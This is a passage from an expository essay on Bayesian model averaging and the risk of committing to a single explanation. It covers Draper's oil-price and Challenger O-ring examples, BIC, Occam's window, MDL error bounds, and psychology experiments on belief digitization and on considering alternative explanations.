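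Draper already knew the outcome when he chose the weights and the size of the errors. He reports that quite different weights led to similar conclusions, and points out that all the information he needed was available in 1980. Dustin and Clarke could not recompute the example because they had neither the data nor the details of the models. The case is good evidence that the published band was too narrow, but weaker evidence that someone averaging over the scenarios in 1980 would have arrived at Draper's distribution. That forecaster could at least have kept updating the weights, and Draper expects that each year's actual price would have shifted weight from the reference scenario towards the optimistic one.

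### When commitment does no damage

For two explanations, the between-explanation variance is w(1 − w)d², where w is the weight of the rival explanation and d is the gap between the two predicted means. Committing to one explanation barely changes the variance if this quantity is small compared with the variance within the explanations.

Committing to one explanation adds little overconfidence when the competing explanations give similar predictions. Andrew Cairns, another discussant of Draper's paper, used this in models of the AIDS epidemic. He fixed the quantities that hardly changed the projected curve when varied within their realistic range, and concentrated on the few that did change it. Predictions that agree within the range of the data may still diverge outside it. In *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021), several fitted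 curves gave similar predictions over most of the range of the data, but beyond it the averaged prediction soon had the widest interval.

Committing to one explanation can also be harmless when it has nearly all the weight. *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* suggests that little may be lost by using a single model that is clearly better than the others. In the example of the line and the curve, cutting the curve's weight to 1% reduces the missing variance from 9 to about 0.36. A forecaster who commits to the line then reports a standard deviation about 14% too small. If the curve had predicted a reading 60 units away instead of 6, the missing variance would be about 36, and the true standard deviation would be about six times the reported one. Even then, a 90% interval would hardly change, because the curve's 1% of the probability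 would fall outside it. Ignoring the curve may therefore be acceptable for routine forecasts, but not for someone mainly concerned with a rare disaster.

The third case is a single explanation that includes wide error terms. Aart de Vos of the Free University in Amsterdam argued that Draper's examples went wrong because the models were deterministic, and that averaging over several deterministic models was not the best cure. A forecaster could instead use one model in which the price drifts at random. If the yearly price changes are independent and have a standard deviation of $8, the standard deviation after six years is $8 × √6, or about $20. The interval widens with distance from the data even though the forecaster uses only one explanation. But a forecaster who estimates the yearly standard deviation from a calm period will again be overconfident.

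Someone who has to commit to one explanation need not choose the most likely one. Spiegelhalter proposed measuring the harm from committing to one explanation by the expected loss in a logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for giving a high probability to what turns out to be true. He applied this to Charles Darwin's comparison of the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants, using six explanations that differed in how common extreme values would be. The most likely explanation had a weight of 29% and an expected loss of 0.0159. Another had a weight of 18% but an expected loss of 0.0048, because its conclusions were closer to those from averaging all six.

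### When a single explanation is underconfident

Committing to one explanation removes the second term of the variance formula, but it also replaces the average variance within explanations with the variance of the chosen one. If the chosen explanation is vague enough, its variance can exceed the total variance of the averaged prediction. For example, the threshold explanation at the chemical plant gives a 50% risk, which has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the averaged prediction.

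This can happen with real data, such as Darwin's measurements of plant heights. In 1935 the statistician R. A. Fisher analysed them on the assumption that the differences in height followed a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao allowed for a family of distributions, including some in which extreme values are more common. Draper notes that an analyst who considers this wider set of distributions can end up more certain about the typical difference. Under the normal distribution, a few extreme pairs of plants inflate the estimated scatter. The alternatives reduce the influence of those pairs, so they can give a narrower range for the typical difference.

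The gap is larger in the space shuttle data. Draper compared six models of O-ring damage. One model, which had a posterior weight of about 6%, used a curved relation between damage and temperature. It gave a variance of 0.204 for the probability of damage at 31°F, more than four times the 0.047 from the average of all six.

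## How people predict from the explanation they favour

Committing to one explanation causes trouble mainly when people ignore its rivals in making predictions. In many psychology experiments where the best answer depends on combining two possibilities, most people predict from the likelier one alone, even after saying they are unsure of it. But some tasks lead people to combine the possibilities, particularly when one of them is dangerous.

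### Predicting from the likeliest category

The first experiments were about categories, which people use to make predictions much as they use explanations. Whether a distant animal is a dog or a fox, for example, affects what it will probably do next. In 1994 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross reported that when people were unsure which category an object belonged to, changing the features of the less likely category did not change their predictions.

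Later experiments found the same result using stories. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and Murphy, 2013) describes one in which a hospital patient with poor eyesight sees a figure in white who is probably a nurse. Some participants read that the figure might instead be an orderly, and others read that it might be a doctor. An orderly is less likely than a doctor to answer a question about medication, yet both groups gave about the same probability that the figure would answer one.

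Comparing groups cannot show how any one person reasoned, so Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, designed a task in which a single answer shows whether a person relied on one explanation or averaged over several. Participants look at coloured shapes that several children have supposedly drawn, then predict the colour of a new square. For example, if Federico has drawn seven squares, four red and three black, and Cyrus has drawn four, all black, then Federico probably drew the new square (7/11, or 64%), and most of his squares are red. But averaging over both children gives black a probability of 7/11 × 3/7 + 4/11 × 1 = 7/11, also 64%. Someone who considers only Federico's squares therefore predicts red, while someone who averages predicts black.

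In *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012), participants put the chance that the likelier child had drawn the shape at around 65%, but they gave the answer that comes from averaging over the two children only 30% of the time. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently predicted from one child and 7 consistently combined the two. The researchers suspected that some of the averaging answers were mistakes, so they gave 19 people a version in which combining the children could not produce that answer. These participants still gave it 12% of the time, compared with 35% in the ordinary version. Allowing for such errors, the researchers estimate that about a quarter of responses really came from combining the children.

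In another experiment, the two children were equally likely to have drawn the shape. The 16 participants recognised this, and usually put the probability at exactly 50%. They still gave the combined answer only 48% of the time, about as often as when one child was more likely (47%). The rest of the time, they picked a child more or less arbitrarily and predicted from that child's drawings.

When participants had to write down a probability for every child instead of only the likeliest, the share of combined answers rose from 34% to 69%. Telling participants the probabilities did not help. Of those who read that one child was 67% likely and another 33%, 32% gave the combined answer, compared with 47% in the standard version, though with 15 people in each group the difference could easily be chance. Murphy and colleagues suggest that working out a probability keeps the less likely category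 in working memory, while people who read the two figures just pick the larger one. If so, a report that lists several scenarios with their probabilities may not stop readers from relying on the likeliest.

Carelessness does not fully explain the problem. In a further experiment, 20 people chose among written justifications for a prediction. They picked the one based on a single child 45% of the time and the one that combined the children 35% of the time.

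### Belief digitization

*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) extended this work from categories to hypotheses. In eight studies, participants learned about two hypotheses that fitted the same information, one more plausible than the other. They agreed that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when making predictions. This happened whether the favoured hypothesis was simpler, fitted the evidence better or had a higher stated probability.

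The name comes from the idea that people treat a belief as a digital bit, either 1 or 0. At the chemical plant, a manager who digitizes might put the stable explanation at 75% and then estimate the risk of the hotter run at 0.1%, although averaging over both explanations gives about 12.6%. This manager could be perfectly calibrated about which explanation is true and still be far too confident that there won't be an accident, so asking "How sure are you of your explanation?" would not reveal the error. Johnson and colleagues think people make this error because they find it hard to simulate what would happen in several hypothetical worlds, which they don't have to do when they state how likely an explanation is.

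In *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) found the same habit when people predicted asset prices. It persisted even when the less likely event had a stated probability of 30%.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Digitization means ignoring the weights of the explanations, but explaining an outcome can also distort those weights. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

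Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed that people temporarily assume a hypothesis is true in order to explain or imagine it. In his account, while they assess how well it explains the evidence, they look for evidence that fits and interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

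People who favour one explanation consider how likely the evidence is under that explanation, but don't compare this with how likely it is under the others, as Bayes' rule requires. A manager who has just used the stable explanation to account for the forty quiet runs may feel surer of it, even though the runs are equally likely under both explanations.

### Asking for a second explanation

If explaining one outcome raises confidence in it, explaining another might lower that confidence. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this in three studies. In the first, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, with balanced evidence about whether risk-taking went with success. Students who explained nothing estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.32 on average. The average was 0.65 among those who had explained why risk-taking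 might help, and −0.17 among those who had explained why it might hurt. When students explained two different relationships, the group averages were between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they explained and in whichever order.

In the third study, during the 1993 season, 115 people who followed baseball read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Most had first explained how the Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might.

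| What participants had explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to win, did little to reduce confidence in the Expos. The second explanation had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the most important rival. Participants who had explained a victory by a plausible second team also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although most of them had not explained a Phillies victory. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining one plausible alternative leads people to consider others.

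Their second study, with 548 students, suggests that considering an alternative explanation can reduce bias even when it favours the same team. Students who explained why a football team might win narrowly and why it might win convincingly remembered more facts in that team's favour, but their predictions were no more biased than those of students who had explained nothing.

The technique removed the confidence added by the first explanation, but the resulting forecasts were not necessarily well calibrated. The baseball followers who had explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance of winning the division, although on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have remained for the other five teams. The Phillies, who were already leading the division, went on to win it.

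### When asking for more alternatives backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that asking people for ten alternatives worked less well than asking for two. Its two experiments were on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned who had won (half of them read that the British had, half that the Gurkhas had) and listed ways the other side could have won.

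In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance on average. Those who knew the outcome and listed two ways the loser could have won gave the loser 45%, and those asked for ten ways gave it 24%. In the second experiment, 79 students judged the chance that the actual winner would win. Those who did not know the outcome put it at 48% on average. Among those who knew, the average was 58% for students who listed nothing, 54% for those asked for two alternatives and 68% for those asked for ten. Asking for ten alternatives made the bias worse, and asking for two did not reliably reduce it, because the difference between 58% and 54% was not statistically significant.

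The students asked to list ten alternatives found the task hard and, on average, listed fewer than ten. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, tested this idea with a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives again increased hindsight bias, but the trend reversed when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

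These experiments concern judgements about past events, and forecasters might react differently. But they could easily make the same mistaken inference. A manager who struggles to think of another way the reactor could fail may conclude that there isn't one, when the real reason for the difficulty is that nobody at the plant knows enough chemistry.

### When people do combine possibilities

Some experimenters have found far more combining than Murphy and Ross did. In a 2011 study by Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell, 98% of predictions in one experiment drew on shapes from across the categories. The researchers suggested that people ignore the categories and count, for instance, all the black squares on display. Counting this way gives the same answer as averaging in the Federico task. Murphy and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much. The two groups used different numbers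 of categories and students from different countries.

People also seem to combine possibilities more often when they have to choose an action. In *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014), online participants chose, for example, a careers book for a student who was 65% likely to study science and 35% likely to study business. One book was useful to 87% of science students but only 3% of business students, so it had about a 58% chance of being useful to this student. Another was useful to 66% of science students and 86% of business students, which gave it the best overall chance, 73%. In problems like this, participants chose the best option overall 70% of the time.

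However, if the student is 95% likely to study science, the first book is the better choice, at about 83% against 67% for the compromise. Participants still chose the compromise about a third of the time when one category was this likely. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting the probabilities in a table may encourage some people to average them without properly weighting the categories. These people avoid digitization but make the opposite mistake, giving an unlikely explanation too much influence.

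People also pay more attention to a less likely possibility when it is dangerous. Zhu and Murphy gave 31 students stories such as one in which a doctor thinks a man's sore throat is a minor infection but mentions a small possibility of a cold in one version and throat cancer in the other. Across the stories, mentioning the dangerous possibility raised students' estimates of the probability of its consequences, such as surgery, by 10.4 percentage points. Mentioning the harmless one raised the estimates for its consequences by only 2.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

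A separate test allows a rough estimate of how much weight the students gave the less likely possibilities. The dangerous consequences were about 55 points more probable if the dangerous possibility was true than if the harmless one was. If both possibilities had the same weight in their own versions of a story, a rise of 10.4 points implies a weight of about 19%. The same calculation gives about 5% for the harmless consequences.

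This is encouraging for forecasts of harm, but readers were less willing to accept a dangerous possibility as the most likely one. When Zhu and Murphy rewrote the stories to make it the most likely, readers agreed that it was only 34% of the time, compared with 57% for the harmless possibility in nearly identical stories. Readers may have been reluctant to believe bad news, or they may have reasoned that cancer is rare.

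Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) argue in *Selective hypothesis testing* that testing a single hypothesis leads to many errors but is often efficient and good enough. Murphy and colleagues designed their drawings so that predicting from the most likely category would give a different answer from averaging over all the categories. In everyday life the two methods often agree, and when they do, using only the most likely category doesn't make the prediction worse.

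Saving effort does not explain all the results, though. Writing down a few probabilities takes little work, and it doubled the share of combined answers. Many people also rejected the combined reasoning when they only had to recognise it as correct.

### What the experiments say about experts

Most of the participants were students or online workers solving short problems. The studies that describe their terms of participation offered no reward for accuracy. That engineers or professional forecasters make the same mistakes in their own fields is mostly an inference. The oil experts' reliance on one scenario in 1980 looks similar, but they may only have wanted to keep their report simple.

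The more direct evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Hirt and Markman found that explaining an Expos victory had less effect on participants who knew more about baseball. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2008 study of clinicians by Hayes and Chen as evidence that expertise protects people from relying on one category, but only within their own field. Johnson and Hill found that investing experience made no difference to digitization in price forecasts.

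Training may help outside the laboratory. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people who had played a game designed to reduce bias made better decisions in a later business case. Their written analyses suggested that they tested their favoured hypothesis in a less one-sided way. The game combined warnings, feedback and practice on several biases, so the result does not show how much people would gain just from considering a second explanation.

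## How averaging works, with the Challenger launch as an example

In the experiments with coloured shapes, participants knew which children might have drawn a shape and could count the drawings. A forecaster with real data usually has to draw up the list of explanations and work out their weights before combining anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the explanations.
2. Give each one a prior.
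3. Work out the probability that each explanation gave to the data, averaged over the possible values of its own unknown quantities.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the priors and these probabilities into posterior weights.
5. Average the explanations' predictions with those weights.

The last two steps use the same arithmetic as the reactor case. The first two require judgement, and the third is usually the hardest to calculate.

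### The list and the priors

An explanation left off the list in effect has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the warning against zero priors Cromwell's rule. Draper therefore favours large models, but nobody can list every possible explanation. He suggests including an alternative if it would have a high posterior weight and its predictions differ substantially from those of the standard explanation.

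Equal priors are a common starting point, but they depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In the printed discussion of Draper's paper, John Tukey imagined one model that gives wide limits and several others that give narrow ones. With twelve narrow models instead of three, the average gives much narrower limits without any new evidence. Draper's remedy is to drop near-duplicates or split a single prior probability among them.

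David Cox of Oxford doubted the value of averaging over models. He had chaired a report on the AIDS epidemic that presented forecasts from 11 models and discussed their merits in two pages, but did not weight them. Weights would have required prior probabilities, and Cox asked where those would have come from. He feared "an air of bogus quantification". Draper replied that analysts face the same question whenever they choose a probability model for observational data. In both cases, he said, they can make an initial choice, check whether it gives sensible answers, and vary it to see how much the conclusions change.

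Experts can sometimes help set the priors. David Madigan of the University of Washington described a method in which the analyst starts with equal priors, asks an expert to make up data, and updates the priors as if those data were real. In one difficult application, the resulting priors led to better predictions than equal ones.

### Why needless flexibility lowers an explanation's weight

Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same make, and each year for ten years its engineers have noted which one broke down first. Pump A broke down first in six of them. One explanation is that the pumps are equally likely to break down first. A more flexible explanation is that pump A breaks down first with some probability p, which could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible before the engineers saw any breakdowns.

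Under the simple explanation, the exact sequence of ten results had a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Under the flexible one, the probability is p^6(1 − p)^4, which depends on p. It is highest at p = 0.6, where it reaches 1 in 837, so the flexible explanation can fit the data better. But nobody knew in advance that p would be 0.6, and at p = 0.1 the same sequence had a probability below one in a million. Averaged over all values of p, the probability is 1 in 2,310. The sequence is therefore about 2.3 times as probable under the simple explanation, which gives that explanation a posterior weight of 69% if the priors are equal.

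Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. If θ stands for the unknown quantities in model M, it is

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

A flexible explanation spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it usually assigns less to the observed one than a simpler explanation does. It can still come out ahead when the simpler explanation fits the data poorly. If pump A had broken down first in nine of the ten years, the flexible explanation would have been ahead by about 9 to 1.

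The penalty depends on how much of an explanation's range fits the data badly. An engineer with good reason to expect p to lie between 0.5 and 0.7 would average over only that range. The sequence would then have a probability of about 1 in 900, slightly higher than under the simple explanation. The prior on p can therefore affect the weights even when every explanation starts out equal.

Lindley thought this averaging removes the problem of overfitting. Adding variables to a regression often makes its predictions worse, even though extra information should help. Lindley blamed least squares and similar methods, which find the best-fitting values without using any prior knowledge about them.

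### The BIC approximation

The integral usually has no exact solution, as a chapter of a Bayesian econometrics textbook, *10.1 Foundation*, points out. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ ln L − (k/2) ln n

Here L is the probability of the data at the model's best-fitting values, k is the number of estimated quantities in the model, and n is the number of observations. Software often reports −2 times the right-hand side, so lower values are better. An explanation's posterior weight is roughly proportional to its prior × L ÷ n^(k/2).

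BIC divides the weight by √n for each extra quantity, because n observations typically narrow a quantity to a range proportional to 1/√n. Only about that share of its prior range fits the data well. For the pumps, √10 is about 3.2, so the flexible explanation's best fit of 1 in 837 becomes about 1 in 2,650. BIC therefore puts the simple explanation ahead by 2.6 to 1, close to the exact 2.3 to 1.

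Draper adds a term, (k/2) ln 2π, which makes the penalty smaller, and reports that it improved accuracy in examples he examined. Adrian Raftery of the University of Washington had found the opposite. Raftery says Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman showed that BIC often does well because its error shrinks as data accumulate if the prior contains about as much information as one typical observation. In the pump example, Draper's version gives the two explanations almost equal weight, which is further from the exact answer.

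### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off. Investigators traced the explosion to a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters had six such joints between them, each with two rubber rings called the primary and secondary O-rings. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether the cold would make the rings more likely to fail.

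Draper estimated the probability that a joint's primary O-ring would erode at 31°F. Erosion damages a ring but does not necessarily lead to loss of the shuttle. For a ring to fail, hot gas also had to blow past it. The data were 138 yes-or-no observations of whether the primary ring had eroded, one for each of the six joints on 23 earlier flights.

In 1989 Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the same records with a logistic regression. This model starts with a straight line in temperature and uses a curve called the logit to turn it into probabilities between 0 and 1. They tried other models but based their estimate on this one. Draper also considered two other curves, the probit and the complementary log-log, and allowed the effect of temperature to be straight, curved or absent. He considered adding the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks.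 From these options he kept six models that he thought covered most of the uncertainty, gave them equal priors and calculated their weights with his version of BIC.

| Model | Mean probability of primary O-ring erosion at 31°F | Variance | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.971 | 0.009 | 0.282 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.900 | 0.0227 | 0.286 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.854 | 0.0327 | 0.300 |
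| Logit, temperature and test pressure | 0.878 | 0.0307 | 0.064 |
| Logit, curved effect of temperature | 0.537 | 0.204 | 0.063 |
| No temperature effect | 0.051 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Average of all six | 0.88 | 0.0473 | |

The weighted average of the models' means is 0.88. Each model gives a range of possible rates of erosion at 31°F, and the variance measures doubt about the true rate. The average variance within the models is 0.0338 and the variance between them is 0.0135. Their sum, 0.0473, is more than twice the variance of the logit model with temperature alone.

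Dalal and colleagues had also arrived at a mean of 0.88, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper's interval runs from 0.33 to 1, so averaging widened the interval and left the mean almost unchanged. Draper equates the information in the single-model estimate to observing about three joints at 31°F, and the information in the averaged estimate to observing only about one.

The mean hardly changed because three similar models have 87% of the weight, and all of them predict a probability between 0.85 and 0.97. Much of the extra width comes from models with little weight. The curved model accounts for more than 40% of the total variance. The model with no temperature effect has a weight of only 0.005, but it accounts for a quarter of the variance between models because its prediction is far from the others.

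Some of those involved in the launch decision had favoured the view that temperature had no effect. At this model's best fit, the records were about 270 times less probable than under the logit model with temperature. Draper's approximation favours the no-effect model by a factor of 4.7 because it has one fewer quantity to estimate, which reduces the ratio to 57 to 1. Someone would have needed to give the no-effect model a prior probability above 97% for it to keep half the weight after seeing the data.

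Both analyses give the same probability of erosion for a single joint, but the wider interval changes the estimate for the six joints together, because they all share the same unknown rate. If the joints are independent once the rate is known, the distribution that Dalal and colleagues reported gives about a 0.5% chance that none of the six primary rings erodes, while the average of Draper's six distributions gives about 3%.

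### How far the Challenger result depends on the weights

Andrew Grieve, the drug-company statistician, pointed out that not everyone would give the six models equal priors, but Draper had tried doubling or halving individual priors and reached similar conclusions. Using ordinary BIC instead of Draper's version also makes little difference. The mean stays at about 0.88, and the variance falls from 0.047 to about 0.042.

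Tukey's point about near-duplicates matters more. Three of the six models have the same straight-line effect of temperature and differ only in the curve that turns it into a probability. If these three split one prior weight between them, so that each of the four ideas about the joints starts at a quarter, the curved model's weight rises from 6% to about 15%. The mean then falls to about 0.84 and the variance rises to about 0.076. Erosion is still very likely, but the uncertainty is considerably greater than in Draper's analysis.

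Michael Lavine of Duke University raised a deeper problem. If more and more flights took place above 53°F, the weight would eventually concentrate on whichever model fitted them best, and the variance at 31°F would shrink to zero, even though those flights provided no direct evidence about 31°F. Draper agreed that the list of models should become finer as data accumulate. He also argued that acknowledging more uncertainty would not remove all information, since the records and engineering knowledge suggest that erosion becomes more likely in the cold.

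John Pratt of Harvard thought a glance at the plotted data was enough. If erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls, the plot shows that its probability at 31°F is at least 10%, but almost nothing else. Dalal and colleagues had gone further by estimating the risk of losing the shuttle from the risk of erosion, and concluded that the launch was unacceptably dangerous. Draper found that averaging reinforced this conclusion. Averaging widened the range of plausible risks, but even more of that range lay above any level the managers could have accepted.

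### The logarithmic score

A general proof supports averaging, but it depends on trusting the weights given to the models. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero and a confident mistake scores far below zero. In *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, Madigan and Raftery (1994) showed that the average has a better expected score than any single model, if the expectation is calculated using the averaged probabilities.

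Spiegelhalter's comment on Draper's paper contains a short proof. Let p̄(y) be the averaged probability of outcome y, and pᵢ(y) the probability under explanation i. The expected advantage of the average is

Σ p̄(y) ln [p̄(y) ÷ pᵢ(y)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the two forecasts are the same. For the two reactor explanations with equal weights, the expected scores are:

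| Forecast of an accident | If the stable explanation is true | If the threshold explanation is true | Overall, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable explanation, 0.1% | −0.01 | −3.45 | −1.73 |
| Threshold explanation, 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average, 25% | −0.29 | −0.84 | −0.56 |

Each explanation beats the average when that explanation is true, so a manager who knew which one was true would not need to average. The average has the best result in the last column because it never does as badly as the stable explanation does when the threshold exists. A manager who rejected the equal weights would have to recalculate that column. The theorem's guarantee does not hold if neither explanation is true, and the average may then be badly wrong.

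### The mixture and the single shortest description

A different kind of guarantee holds however small the true explanation's prior is, as long as that explanation is on the list. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied forecasters who predict an endless sequence one symbol at a time. One forecaster averages over all the explanations, which they call predicting with a mixture. Another follows the minimum description length (MDL) principle and predicts only from the explanation that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If an explanation's length in bits is −log₂ of its prior, this means choosing the explanation that is most probable given the data.

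At each step, the error is the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the true ones, added up over the possible symbols. Let w be the prior of the true explanation. The total expected error over the whole infinite sequence is

- at most ln(1/w) for the mixture
- at most 21/w for the single shortest description.

An explanation that takes ten bits to describe has a prior of 1/1,024. The bound is about 7 for the mixture and about 21,500 for the single description. Each extra bit adds 0.69 to the mixture's bound and doubles the bound for the single description.

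Ray Solomonoff found the first bound in 1978. It holds because the mixture includes the true explanation with weight w, so the mixture always gives the data at least w times the probability that the true explanation gives them. The mixture's total logarithmic score can therefore never fall more than ln(1/w) below the true explanation's, however long the sequence. The expected shortfall at each step is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the expected total of the squared errors is also at most ln(1/w).

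A forecaster who follows one explanation at a time has no such limit on total error. If the true explanation has prior w, up to 1/w explanations can have a prior at least that large, because the priors sum to at most one. The forecaster may have to follow and abandon many of them in turn, making a large error each time.

Poland and Hutter give an example that is easy to apply to a reactor. Suppose there are 1,000 explanations with equal priors. One predicts that no run will ever cause trouble, and it is true. Each of the other 999 predicts that trouble will start at a different run, from run 1 to run 999, and continue from then on. Each run without trouble rules out one false explanation. A forecaster who averages over the remaining explanations gives trouble a probability of 1/1,000 on the first run, 1/999 on the second and 1/998 on the third. The total error over all the runs is only about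 1.3.

Suppose a forecaster compares the shortest description of the record followed by trouble with the shortest description of the record followed by another quiet run. These descriptions are the same length, so the forecaster predicts a 50% chance of trouble 999 times in a row, for a total error of about 500. A forecaster who commits to one explanation and breaks ties unluckily can do worse, by predicting trouble with certainty on each of those runs.

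The large bound describes the worst case, and the error may matter much less in practice. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the candidate explanations are a fair coin and a series of slightly biased ones. The total error of the single description is again roughly proportional to 1/w, but it is spread over an enormous number of tosses, so the error on each toss soon becomes small, which they call tolerable. A follow-up, *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, examines which kinds of model avoid the gap, because computing the mixture is often impractical.

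*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) extends the theory to forecasters who find only an approximately shortest description. One of its results bounds the error that a single false explanation can cause. If a forecaster follows the false explanation only while it has given the data at least c times the probability that the true one gave them, the total expected error from following it is at most 42/c. For a forecaster who requires a hundredfold lead, that is less than half a unit over the whole sequence, because a false explanation rarely gets so far ahead. Committing to one explanation is therefore most dangerous when the forecaster acts on small leads or faces many false explanations.

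### Approximating a large sum

Draper could average over six models with a calculator, but most lists of candidate models are far longer. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10^18 possible causal graphs, according to Madigan and Raftery's 1991 technical report, which preceded their article. They had hoped that a few graphs would have nearly all the weight. Typically a few had much more weight than the rest, but the very many with small weights still contributed substantially to the total.

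Madigan and Raftery's solution, Occam's window, shortens the list of models by dropping any whose posterior weight is less than a twentieth of the best model's. It also drops a model if a simpler version of it has a higher weight. In data on 1,841 men and six risk factors for heart disease, the method kept only four causal graphs, two of which had 92% of the remaining weight. Madigan and Raftery regarded this as more than an approximation. They thought a proper account of uncertainty should leave out theories that predict much worse than their competitors, because scientists discard such theories.

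In the Challenger example, the window removes the models responsible for most of the extra uncertainty. It excludes the model with no temperature effect because that model's weight is only a sixtieth of the best model's. It also excludes the curved model and the model with test pressure, because each contains the simpler logit model, which has a higher weight. Averaging over the three straight-line models that remain gives a variance of about 0.024, half of Draper's figure.

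Sampling keeps every model on the list. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, a computer takes a random walk from model to model, for instance by proposing to add or remove one variable. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, it always accepts a move to a model with a higher posterior weight, and it accepts a move to a model with a lower weight with a probability equal to the new model's weight divided by the current one's. A walk among the Challenger models would accept a proposed move from the straight logit model to the curved one 0.063/0.286, or 22%, of the time. In the long run, the walk visits each model in proportion to its weight, so the plain average of the predictions from the models visited approaches the weighted average over all the models.

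The computer needs only ratios of weights, so it never has to add up the whole list. Reversible-jump sampling, a more general version, also moves between models with different numbers of unknown quantities. But a walk can get stuck among similar models, and a short one will miss rare explanations, which is a serious weakness if one of them predicts a disaster. Among 1,000 independent draws, an explanation with a weight of 0.5% will appear about five times, and one with a weight of 1 in 100,000 will probably not appear.

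An ensemble combines the predictions of several models that already exist. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, does roughly this by taking a weighted average of forecasts of political and other social events. Many machine-learning ensembles consist of the same network trained several times, with every copy given equal weight. This approximates the averaged prediction only if the training runs produce each explanation roughly in proportion to its posterior weight. Networks with the same design and data may instead all make the same mistake, like the 50 medical models that agreed on the same wrong diagnosis.

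A neural network can also learn to produce the average directly. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) repeatedly drew an explanation from the prior, simulated a dataset from it, and trained a network to predict a hidden outcome from the rest of the dataset. They never gave the network the explanation that had produced the data, so to get the best expected logarithmic score, it had to predict the average over all the explanations that could have produced it. AI researchers have proposed related methods for estimating the risk of an AI system's actions.

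In one test, Müller and colleagues trained the network only on functions that jump from one level to another. Given points from a gentle slope, it predicted a smooth rise, because many different jumps could have produced points like these and their average is smooth. The exact calculation gave nearly the same curve. But when the data were very improbable under the prior, the network's predictions stopped following the average and copied the nearest points instead. Its training had included few such datasets. The network's approximation was least reliable on unusual data, for which a forecaster may most need a sound average.

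### Evidence from held-out data

Analysts can also test whether averaging helps by using data they have set aside. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Madigan reported that averaging had predicted held-out cases better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen, in most of the datasets the Washington group had analysed. These included regressions and survival data. *Bayesian model averaging for linear regression models* reports the same result for both Occam's window and sampling. Hoeting and colleagues also found that averaging improved predictions in their examples.

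The results are encouraging, but the researchers who reported them had developed the methods, and the research groups share members. Better prediction also does not always mean better calibration. A logarithmic score can improve because the forecasts separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones more sharply, even if the 90% intervals still contain the outcome less than 90% of the time. Madigan, Raftery and colleagues (1994), in *Strategies for Graphical Model Selection*, attribute poor calibration to relying on one selected model, but to show that averaging corrects it, researchers would have to count how often its intervals contain the held-out outcomes. Draper noted that few analysts outside weather forecasting made such checks, and that little was known about how averaging compared in practice with other ways of handling model uncertainty.

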